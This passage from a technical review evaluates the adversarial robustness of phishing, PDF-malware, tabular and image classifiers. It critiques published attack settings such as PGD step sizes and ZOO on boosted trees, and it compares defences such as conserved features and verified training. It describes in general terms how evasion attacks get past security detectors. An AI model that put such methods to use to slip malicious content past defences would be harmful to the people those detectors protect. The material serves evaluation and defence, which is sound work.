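Detection fell and false alarms rose in every later test, so changing the cut-off could not have fixed both. Time is not the only cause, because the forest trained on 2016 data did slightly worse on both measures with 2019 addresses than with 2024 ones, and gradual ageing would not produce that pattern. The data also came from four repositories, and switching repositories can harm performance as much as a change of year.

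Fernando and Komninos ran a second set of tests that supports this reading. They took three existing datasets, each covering one to three years, and trained on the earlier part of each. The random forest detected between 94% and 97% of the later phishing examples, with false positive rates of 3% to 6%. The comparison is rough because these periods are shorter and the features differ, but a year or so of ageing within one dataset reduced performance far less than moving between repositories.

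The researchers partly recovered the lost accuracy by comparing each address with typical phishing and legitimate examples, and reversing the forest's classification when the address was closer to the other class. For the forest trained on 2016 data, detection of 2024 phishing rose from 56.9% to 74.1%, and the false positive rate fell from 19.3% to 10.3%. The lower false positive rate was still a hundred times what Google needed.

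Another detector seems to have aged better. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports a loss of only about 10% on 6,000 websites from January 2026, for a model trained on data nearly five years older. However, the legitimate half of the test came from a ranking of popular domains. Popular sites differ from phishing pages in many ways that a small shop's site does not, so the test may understate how often the detector flags legitimate sites.

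*PhreshPhish* (2025) provides a dataset of phishing websites designed for this kind of question. All its test pages are later than its training pages, and it limits the overlap between the two.

### When the two kinds of stability coincide

When phishers cause the drift, features that are hard to edit mostly stay predictive. If detectors rely on where a page's links point, phishers have a reason to rearrange their links, and over the years the feature loses its predictive value on new pages. Phishers have the same reason to acquire older domains when detectors rely on domain age, but doing so takes more work. A hard-to-edit feature can still lose its predictive value if phishers find an easy way around that work, for instance by hacking established websites in large numbers.

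A feature that is hard for a phisher to edit can also stop being predictive because somebody else causes the change, as with the certificate rule. Conversely, a feature that is easy to edit can keep its direction in another dataset. More slashes, percent signs and @ signs indicated phishing in both collections that Mia and colleagues compared, although a phisher can remove many of these characters by choosing another address.

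Resemblance to a brand on a domain the brand doesn't own should stay predictive longer than any of these features, because impersonation depends on it. But the logos used to measure resemblance go out of date, and Phishpedia missed many phishing pages until researchers added newer logos to its list.

One change can occasionally make a detector more stable both under attack and on new data. The detector in *CyberCane* scores the most phishing-like segment of each email instead of the whole email. This defeated padding with harmless text and cut false alarms on unfamiliar legitimate mail by a further factor of 1.2 to 2.7.

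Few studies test the same features against both attacks and new data. Lee and colleagues attacked their forests thoroughly, but tested them on a random tenth of pages collected in a single summer. Fernando and Komninos tested on data from later years, but without an attacker. In a 2026 preprint, Yegi tested the same phishing-address classifiers on both new datasets and adversarial changes, and found that performance and feature importance shifted considerably. However, importance measures how much a classifier relies on a feature, not whether the feature still predicts the correct label.

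The most direct comparison comes from network security. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested the same intrusion detectors against altered traffic and against kinds of attack missing from their training data, and found that success at one did not imply success at the other. Detection of unfamiliar attacks could also depend on the random seed alone. One neural network caught 88.2% of unfamiliar botnet traffic when trained with one seed and none when trained with four others.

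A similar test for phishing would need dated pages with infrastructure features recorded while each page was live. A domain's age or visitor rank looked up months later differs from the value a classifier would have received at the time.

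## Which published robustness figures can be relied on?

A robustness test can only show that particular attacks failed. Another change within the same limit might still have fooled the classifier, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a high bound. The combined random forest on DeltaPhish, for example, looked robust until the attacker could see its score.

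Random trials don't solve this problem, because they rarely include the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker looks for it deliberately. They also report that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong about how well it worked.

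### One full step or many small ones

Many published figures come from two attacks that use the gradient to tell whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the classifier's error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves every feature once, by the full limit ε, in the direction that increases the error:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

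*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at *x*ₜ))

Here "clip" pulls back any feature that has moved further than ε from its original value.

Suppose an attack can change each feature by at most 0.3, and one feature starts at 1.0. If raising the feature increases the error, FGSM sets it to 1.3. PGD with steps of 0.05 raises it to 1.05, then checks again which direction increases the error. After a few steps the other features have changed too, and lowering this one may now increase the error. PGD can then lower it, but FGSM can't because it takes only one step.

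PGD is therefore normally the stronger attack. Against logistic regression, the two attacks end at the same point if PGD's steps are large enough to reach the limit, because the best direction for each feature never changes. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to check that an attack with many steps does better than one with a single step. If the many-step attack does worse, it is probably faulty.

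### Ten steps of 0.01

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (February 2026), Rajhans and Khawarey trained a small neural network to detect phishing and attacked it at ten limits on the change to each feature, from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Its accuracy was 0.91 without an attack. At a limit of 0.3, FGSM reduced it to 0.30 but PGD reduced it only to about 0.72, which is suspicious because PGD is usually the stronger attack. They attributed the difference mainly to the way PGD clips its changes, and suggested that many-step attacks are not always stronger on tabular data.

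The cause is simpler. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 from its starting value. At a limit of 0.3 it used no more than a third of the permitted change, and nothing ever needed clipping. At the six tested limits above 0.1, PGD could only repeat the attack it had already made at 0.1. (A random starting point would have let it go further, but the paper does not describe one.)

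The published results fit this explanation. Rajhans and Khawarey summarise each attack with a "robustness index", which is the average accuracy over all limits from 0 to 0.3. If accuracy falls steadily from 0.91 to 0.72 as the limit rises to 0.1, and then stays level because the attack can go no further, the index is ⅓ × 0.815 + ⅔ × 0.72 = 0.75, close to the reported 0.76. If accuracy fell steadily over the whole range, the index would be 0.82.

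The true robust accuracy at 0.3 is therefore no higher than FGSM's 0.30, and a working PGD attack might have reduced it further. The 0.30 also isn't a detection rate, because the researchers must have altered legitimate pages as well as phishing ones, which phishers have no reason to do. Half the pages in the data are legitimate, and a network with 91% accuracy must classify at least 82% of those correctly. If the attack had hidden every phishing page and left the legitimate ones alone, accuracy would have fallen only to about 0.41.

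The February paper is also unclear about which data it used. It describes 11,000 examples with 30 features, which sounds like the UCI benchmark. But the features it names, such as NumDash and PctExtResourceUrls, are not in that benchmark, and the paper's download link leads to a different collection. In a later paper, the same researchers describe that collection as 10,000 examples with 48 features. Readers therefore can't compare the February paper's results directly with the evasion costs that Allagan and colleagues measured on the UCI data.

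Rajhans and Khawarey then tried adversarial training, using FGSM with a limit of 0.05 to alter a number of examples equal to a fifth of each training batch. Accuracy without an attack fell from 0.91 to 0.89. The robustness index rose from 0.61 to 0.71 under FGSM and from 0.72 to 0.87 under PGD.

The PGD gain is evidence only about changes of up to 0.1. Its size is also doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives the original network's index as 0.76, which would make the gain 0.11. The step-size error doesn't affect the FGSM gain, but the network was trained on FGSM examples, and a network can learn to resist one attack without resisting a stronger one. The paper's only other attack was the faulty PGD.

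The results for UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic, are harder to believe. After adversarial training, the classifier was 73% accurate on unmodified data, but its robustness index was 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. The index is an average accuracy under attack, which should not be higher than the accuracy on unmodified data. Either the attacks made the classifier more accurate or the table contains a mistake.

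### Testing the step size

Reviewers questioned the weak PGD results, and Rajhans and Khawarey returned to them in July in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026). They kept the number of steps at ten and tried five step sizes. The table shows their results on UNSW-NB15 and the furthest each attack could move a feature when the limit was 0.3. A lower index means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Furthest possible change | Robustness index |
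|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only when its steps were large enough to reach the perturbation limit. This was also true on the phishing data, where PGD overtook FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 or more. This confirms that the February result came from the attack's settings.

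The explanation in the July paper is still wrong. Rajhans and Khawarey treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, and conclude that PGD falls short at small limits and recovers at large ones. The steps add up to only 0.10, so PGD can reach small limits but falls short at large ones. Rajhans and Khawarey also call the problem specific to standardised tabular data, although steps that are too short would weaken PGD on any data.

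They advise setting the step size to the limit divided by the number of steps. This is the smallest size that lets a feature reach the limit, and it works only if every step moves the feature in the same direction. With larger steps, a feature can change direction and still reach the limit. The July paper also reports more modest figures for adversarial training, with the index rising by 0.08 to 0.12 and accuracy falling by 2% to 4%.

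### Why gradient estimates fail on trees

FGSM and PGD need a gradient, which decision trees don't have. An attack called ZOO tries to estimate one instead. It raises a feature very slightly, measures how much the classifier's error changes, and divides that by the amount the feature was raised. This works if the classifier's output varies smoothly.

A decision tree's output changes in steps. Suppose a tree checks whether more than 31% of a page's links lead to other domains, and 75% of the links on the Harrow Bank page do. Changing the share to 74% or 76% leaves the result the same, so ZOO estimates a gradient of zero, which doesn't show which way to change the share. Cutting the share to 30% would change the result, but the changes ZOO tests are too small to reach that point.

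Square Attack makes random changes within the limit and keeps those that increase the classifier's error, without estimating a gradient. HopSkipJump searches for the boundary between the two classes using only the classifier's verdicts. Rajhans and Khawarey used all three attacks on a random forest and on XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. The table gives their results on the phishing data.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Index, ZOO | Index, HopSkipJump | Index, Square Attack |
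|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |

XGBoost appears almost invulnerable under ZOO, and more robust than the random forest, but it is much less robust under Square Attack. A developer who had tested only with ZOO would have picked the wrong classifier.

ZOO failed even though it used 980 queries per page at each limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack. The researchers also let ZOO test more of the features and take up to 200 steps instead of 20, but neither change weakened XGBoost on the phishing data. They conclude that the failure is inherent in XGBoost's step-shaped output. That goes slightly too far, since they don't report trying larger test changes, which would cross more of the trees' thresholds. But the gap itself is reliable, since it averaged 0.575 on the phishing data and varied little across five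 repetitions with different seeds.

The same result also appeared with CatBoost, another boosted-tree method. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a CatBoost model on 1,000 records of network traffic. ZOO changed none of the model's verdicts, while A2PM, which alters values within set ranges, changed 89.2% of them.

Rajhans and Khawarey also provide some evidence on adversarial training for boosted trees, which Simonetto and colleagues did not attack in their benchmark. They altered phishing training examples with Square Attack, added them to the original data, and retrained the models. XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.37 to 0.76, with almost no loss of accuracy on unmodified pages. The random forest's index fell from 0.77 to 0.72. The XGBoost gain is large, but the researchers trained and tested with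 the same attack, and 150 random attempts may miss a change that a longer search would find.

Even the stronger attack is a poor test of robustness against phishers, because its limit rules out edits that they could make in minutes. Flipping a yes-or-no feature changes it by at least two standard deviations, nearly seven times the limit of 0.3.

### Attacks that ignore the relations between features

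An attack can also fail because it produces impossible combinations of values. Simonetto and colleagues ran two versions of their attack on phishing addresses, one that followed their 14 rules for a possible address and one that ignored them. After standard training, the RLN network still detected 90.1% of phishing addresses and TabTransformer 82.5% when the attack ignored the rules, but both detected only about one in ten when it followed them.

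An attack with fewer restrictions should be stronger, but it looked weaker here because the benchmark counts impossible addresses as failed attacks, even if a slightly different, possible address would have worked. This error makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

The choice of attack can also reverse a decision about whether to use adversarial training. This training reduces RLN's detection rate from 90.1% to 56.6% against the attack that ignores the rules, but it is a large improvement against the attack that follows them.

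Silva and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests may instead exaggerate how vulnerable a classifier is, because they can count impossible examples as successes. The HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of CatBoost's verdicts when it could use any values, and 42.9% when the researchers corrected the results to permitted values. Without the correction, columns that should contain only 0 or 1 had values as high as 247,739.

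Their own results show why discounting impossible examples isn't enough. Their evaluation tool, AURORA, gives such examples less weight, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. The classifier then scored 73 out of 100 in the worst case, which AURORA labels "robust", but it scored only 13 against attacks that kept to permitted values. A2PM had changed more verdicts with permitted values than HopSkipJump had with impossible ones, so the 81.8% was not an exaggeration in this case, although the impossible examples provided no evidence about the possible ones.

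An attack may not work even if all its feature values are permitted. Silva and colleagues let A2PM switch a connection's protocol, which could stop a real intrusion from working. In phishing, Gressel and colleagues' attack lost most of its effect when they built real pages instead of editing feature values.

### What a credible evaluation contains

*A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* shows how an easy test can produce reassuring figures. Two of its five simulated attacks added subdomains or extra parameters to the address. Detectors usually treat high counts of these as suspicious, so a phisher trying to evade detection would be more likely to reduce them. The detector's false positive rate was 1.26%, which the researchers call acceptable in practice. If 1% of addresses were phishing, that rate would produce about 1,250 false alarms for every 1,000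 correct ones.

A reader should expect a credible evaluation of a phishing classifier to include:

- The attacker's limits, stated as edits a phisher could make, with their cost and whether the phisher sees verdicts or scores. Allagan and colleagues' edit costs are debatable, but a reader can at least argue with them.
- Valid pages. Ideally, the researchers build the altered pages and run the feature extractor again. If they can only edit feature values, the attack should search among possible combinations from the start.
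- An attack suited to the model. For a neural network, that means PGD with steps that can reach the limit, and for trees, an attack that doesn't rely on small changes in the score. Carlini and colleagues add that the attack should be designed to defeat the particular defence, on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works.
- The false positive rate before and after any defence.

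## Does the same gap appear outside phishing?

Allagan and colleagues recommended features that are hard to edit, but never tested a phishing classifier that used only those features. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) ran the corresponding experiment on malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Such a file exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, often using JavaScript. PDFs suit this research well because researchers can open an altered file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does, to see whether the attack still works. There is no similarly quick test of whether an altered phishing page still deceives people.

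### Finding the features that an attack needs

A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, which refer to one another and form a tree. Tong and colleagues studied four classifiers. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, use structural features, each of which records whether the file contains a particular path through the tree. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the numerical values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each one is zero.

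The researchers found the conserved features, which the attack cannot work without, in three steps:

1. They deleted the objects of a malicious file one at a time and ran each result in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the deleted feature was not conserved.
2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file, and again dropped the feature if the malicious behaviour continued.
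3. They merged the lists from different files, and dropped a feature if at least three times as many files could do without it as needed it.

This left 8 conserved features out of SL2013's 6,087, 7 out of Hidost's 961 and 4 out of PDFRate-B's 135. Some of them, such as the presence of pages, are just as common in harmless PDFs. When the researchers used a statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. Ordinary training would therefore often not favour a feature that the attack needs.

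A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features withstood every attack in the main test. But at a false positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of unaltered malicious files. If 1% of files were malicious, it would raise more than four false alarms for every correct one.

### Training against simulated attacks

The main test used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects over many rounds. It receives the classifier's score and uses the sandbox to check that the altered file still works. Tong and colleagues measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed.

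Training on files from EvadeML is slow, so researchers usually simulate the attacker by changing feature values directly. The simulated attacker starts from a malicious file's features, *m*, and looks for new values *x* that minimise

*f*(*x*) + λ · Σ (*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²

where *f* is the classifier's score, which is higher for more suspicious files, and λ sets the penalty for changes. The researchers added the results to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In a second version, the simulated attacker had to leave the conserved features unchanged.

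| Classifier | Ordinary training | Retrained on simulated attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R (content, numbers) | 2% | 100% | Not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate-B (content, yes or no) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

The simulation worked poorly for the structural classifiers because it could remove features the malware needs to work. An unrestricted simulated attacker can delete the path to the script, which in a real file would remove the attack. The classifier is then trained partly on harmless files. Keeping the conserved features fixed made the simulated files closer to ones that a real attacker could use.

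Tong and colleagues do not really explain why the simpler simulation was enough for the content-based classifiers. For PDFRate-B, the yes-or-no coding is a likely reason. An attacker can raise a count as far as they like by adding harmless objects, but once a yes-or-no feature is 1, adding more objects does not change it.

Holding the conserved features fixed also improved performance on unmodified files. After the simple simulation, Hidost's AUC, a ranking score, was above 99%, but its detection rate dropped markedly at false positive rates below 1%. With the conserved features fixed, Hidost's AUC was about 99.8% and SL2013's stayed above 99.9%. At very low false positive rates, both classifiers still did slightly worse than the versions retrained on EvadeML files.

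The choice of conserved features affects robustness in ways that are hard to predict. When the researchers fixed only the features related to JavaScript, SL2013's robustness rose from 87% to 100%, but Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%.

### Attacks that the training did not anticipate

Retraining on EvadeML files worked very well against EvadeML but not against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add, completely defeated most of the retrained classifiers. The classifiers trained on simulated attacks with conserved features held fixed still detected every file. For SL2013, a developer who tested only with EvadeML would have preferred the weaker defence.

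A classifier can also miss conserved features if its extractor cannot read them, as when Phishpedia fails to recognise a recoloured logo. Tong and colleagues wrote the names of key entries in an alternative notation that PDF readers understand but PDFRate's extractor did not. The malware still worked, but a classifier that used only the conserved features detected none of it. The version of PDFRate-B that kept its other features, and was trained on simulated attacks that left the conserved ones unchanged, still detected 98% of the files. Conserved features thus worked better for making the simulated attacks realistic than as the classifier's only features.

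### Proving that no allowed change works

All these figures come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, instead trained neural networks for which a program can prove that no change of a given kind will succeed. They limit how many of the PDF tree's 42 main branches the attacker may change, but the attacker can insert or delete anything within a permitted branch. The branch that holds the pages has 1,195 features by itself.

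The proof replaces each feature the attacker controls with its whole range, from 0 to 1, and calculates the range of outputs the network could produce. Suppose a tiny classifier computes 2*a* − *b* and flags a file if the result is above zero. If *a* is fixed at 1 and the attacker controls *b*, the result must lie between 1 and 2, so the attacker can't evade detection by changing *b*. During training, the researchers added the worst loss in the calculated range to the ordinary loss.

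The table gives the share of malicious files for which they could prove that the classifier would withstand every change of the kind shown.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Deletions in one branch | Insertions in one branch | Deletions in two branches | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
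| Branch-removing ensemble | 0.26% | 97.2% | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Monotonic trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Verified training, two properties | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Verified training, three properties | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

Zero means that the program found no proof of robustness, not that every file can evade the classifier. Against the adversarially trained network, a gradient attack limited to insertions in one branch failed on 84.6% of files. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the proved figure of zero and the 84.6% measured under attack.

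The ensemble is a simple way to guarantee protection against an attacker who inserts harmless material in one branch. It removes each branch in turn and flags the file if any of the resulting versions looks malicious. One of those versions will not contain the inserted material. The monotonic trees guarantee that adding features cannot make a file look less suspicious, which protects against insertions but not deletions.

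The guarantees came with more false alarms. If 1% of files were malicious, a network given verified training for two properties would raise about 550 false alarms for every 1,000 malicious files, compared with about 70 for the standard network. Some earlier attempts did far worse. Chen and colleagues cite a PDF classifier whose false positive rate rose to 85% after retraining on altered malware.

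An attacker who ignores the limits set by the verified properties can still evade detection. An improved version of EvadeML eventually got every file past the network verified for two properties, although it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the standard network. The network verified for three properties still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack designed specifically against it. Inserting malicious content into a harmless PDF, which none of the verified properties covers, worked about half the time.

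### Better features instead of better training

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, blame the features themselves. They convert each PDF object into text that resembles computer code, use a language model to turn the text into numbers, and give a second network these numbers and the references between objects. They report that the classifier withstood every attack in their strongest test, with a false positive rate of 0.07%. The standard network in the table above has the same rate, so on this evidence robustness did not increase false alarms. But they tested particular attacks and did not prove robustness, and accuracy fell from 99.93% to 96.62% on a broader collection of files.

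They put the false positive rate of the classifier from Tong and colleagues at 4.96%, which is higher than an AUC above 99.9% might suggest. They also write that the method from Chen and colleagues raised false positives by 1.78%, but in the original results that is the rate for the monotonic trees, which Chen and colleagues included for comparison.

### Credit, botnets, patients and other malware

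*Tabular Bench* tests neural networks on four tasks besides phishing: identifying loans that will not be repaid, traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), intensive-care patients who will die, and malicious Windows programs. In each task, the attacker tries to make the network miss cases it should flag. The table gives detection rates under attack for standard training and for adversarial training.

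| Network | Loans | Botnets | Patients | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% | 94% → 95% |
| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 94.1% → 97.1% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 94% → 96% |
| VIME | 2.4% → 10.4% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 50.3% → 52.1% | 95% → 92% |
| STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 63.8% → 45.2% | 93% → 93% |
| TabNet | 0.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 97% → 99% |

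(For STG on patients after standard training, the benchmark's summary gives 50.3%, but its detailed results give 63.8%.)

The standard networks detected 66% to 70% of bad loans without an attack, but four of the five lost nearly all of those detections under attack. The malware networks lost almost none of theirs. On botnets, with the same features and the same attacker, TabTransformer and STG kept all their detections, while TabNet lost all of its detections.

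The trade-offs of closing the gap varied just as much. Adversarial training raised VIME's botnet detection under attack from 40.8% to 94.0%, with no change in detection or precision on unmodified traffic. Only 0.7% of that traffic came from botnets, yet more than 99% of VIME's alarms were correct. On loans, adversarial training raised RLN's detection under attack from 0% to 63%, while the share of good loans wrongly flagged rose slightly, from an already very high level of about 37% to 39%.

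TabNet's figures after adversarial training are mostly uninformative. It flagged no loans and predicted death for about 98% of the patients who survived, so its 58.4% in the table is not evidence of robustness.

Part of the variation comes from which features the attacker can change. Simonetto and colleagues hold 19 of the 47 loan features fixed because the lender controls them. In the botnet data, the attacker can change 432 of 756 features but cannot reduce the number of connections. A network that relies on the fixed features will be robust without special training, but TabNet and VIME evidently did not rely on them enough. For the patient data, it isn't clear who the attacker would be, since hardly anyone has a reason to make a dying patient look healthy.

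The distance limit matters even more, because the usual limit of 0.5 is too small to flip a yes-or-no feature. Many of the malware task's 24,222 features describe which outside functions a program uses. If the benchmark codes these as yes or no, the attacker cannot add even one function, though a malware author easily could.

In the PDF results, an unrestricted gradient attack needed at most 19 feature changes per file to defeat the standard network from Chen and colleagues completely. Nineteen yes-or-no changes amount to a distance of √19, or about 4.4, and even one change is a distance of 1. Under a limit of 0.5, the attack could not have changed anything, and the same fragile network would have looked perfectly robust. The malware networks' 93% or more may therefore reflect the limit as much as the features.

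### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the botnet example, adversarial training did not reduce VIME's accuracy on unmodified inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that in some problems a robust classifier must be less accurate on such inputs, however much data the developer has.

Their example has two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and two kinds of feature. The first feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and the attacker cannot usefully change it. The other *d* features are very weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

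Averaging the weak features gives an accurate classifier. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that mean to −0.03*y*. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite class, and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time.

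The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

δ · *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a standard accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

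This happens because attacked examples look like rare unmodified ones. In 5% of unmodified examples, the first feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so its predictions must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the first. An attack on an ordinary example, where the first feature is right, makes the weak features wrong. This produces the same kind of disagreement, so the classifier again follows the weak features and is right at most a fifth of the time. Since 95% of examples are ordinary, its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

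In this model, the strongest single feature is the robust one. In the earlier phishing example, the strongest feature was not robust, but in both cases the extra accuracy comes from features that the attacker can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues also made a classifier for handwritten digits more robust by ordinary training on only the features most strongly correlated with the label. As they added weaker features, accuracy rose and robustness fell. Removing editable columns from a phishing classifier applies the same idea.

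Whether real images resemble this model is disputed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they don't, because images of different classes in the standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It attributes the trade-off to current training methods. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that some of the altered points in the example are not proper adversarial examples. If the first feature was already wrong and the attacker reverses the rest, every feature indicates the other class, so the original label may no longer be correct.

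The second objection is weak for phishing. A fake login page remains fraudulent whatever its feature values are, because the label depends on what the page does. The first objection doesn't transfer easily either. With a fixed list of coarse features, a phisher can often give a page the same values as a legitimate one, and then no classifier using that list can distinguish the two.

### What robustness costs in images

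RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with standard ones. When an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly. An ordinary network tested by Ilyas and colleagues scored 0.0% under a comparable attack, so adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack. But the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model, so it makes about thirteen times as many errors on them.

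| Images and limit | Robust models, unmodified images | Robust models, attacked images | Ten most robust models, unmodified images | Best standard model | Average loss against a similar standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 93.8% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 74.9% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
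| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 77.9% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column is a better measure of the gap caused by adversarial training, because the best standard models often use more powerful designs. About half of these comparisons use a related network because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. All 30 ImageNet comparisons use the exact network, so the 8.5-point gap is the most reliable of the four figures.

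CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, and making a classifier robust reduces its accuracy more than twice as much on CIFAR-100. This is probably because telling similar classes apart depends more on fine detail, which an attacker can change within the limit.

### The domains compared

The table uses one set of results for each domain. The gap column compares performance without and with an attack after standard training.

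| Domain | Who or what limits the attacker | Robust features known in advance? | Gap after standard training | Price of closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | In practice, time, money and outside parties; in the benchmark, a distance chosen by researchers | Partly, such as domain age, unless the phisher has an old domain | Detection falls from 93–94% to 9–58% | For three of five networks, 1.4 to 3.1 points more false positives, and only 56–70% detection under attack |
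| PDF malware | The file must still carry out its attack | Yes, after sandbox tests | EvadeML evades SL2013 on 84% of files and Hidost on 98% | From slightly lower detection at very low false positive rates to a false positive rate of about 5% |
| Loans | The lender fixes some features; researchers choose the distance | Partly | Detection falls from 66–70% to 0–54% | About 2 points more false positives for RLN; some networks do not recover |
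| Botnet traffic | Network rules and fixed features; researchers choose the distance | Partly | Detection falls from 95–98% to 0–95% | Nothing measurable for VIME |
| CIFAR-10 images | Researchers choose the limit on pixel changes | No, networks have to learn them | Accuracy falls from 95% to 0% | About 6 points of accuracy compared with the best standard model, and a quarter of attacked images still misclassified |

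These gaps cannot be ranked by size, because a distance of 0.5 between loan applications, a change of 8/255 in a pixel and a working edit to a PDF have no common unit. The accuracy lost by making a classifier robust is somewhat easier to compare. The loss was smallest for botnets, where the features that survived the attack were enough to identify almost all the malicious traffic. It was large for images, where high accuracy seems to depend on details that the attacker can change.

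Knowing the robust features in advance helped most with PDFs, but mainly because it made the simulated attacks realistic. The few features that malware needed were not enough to distinguish it from harmless files.
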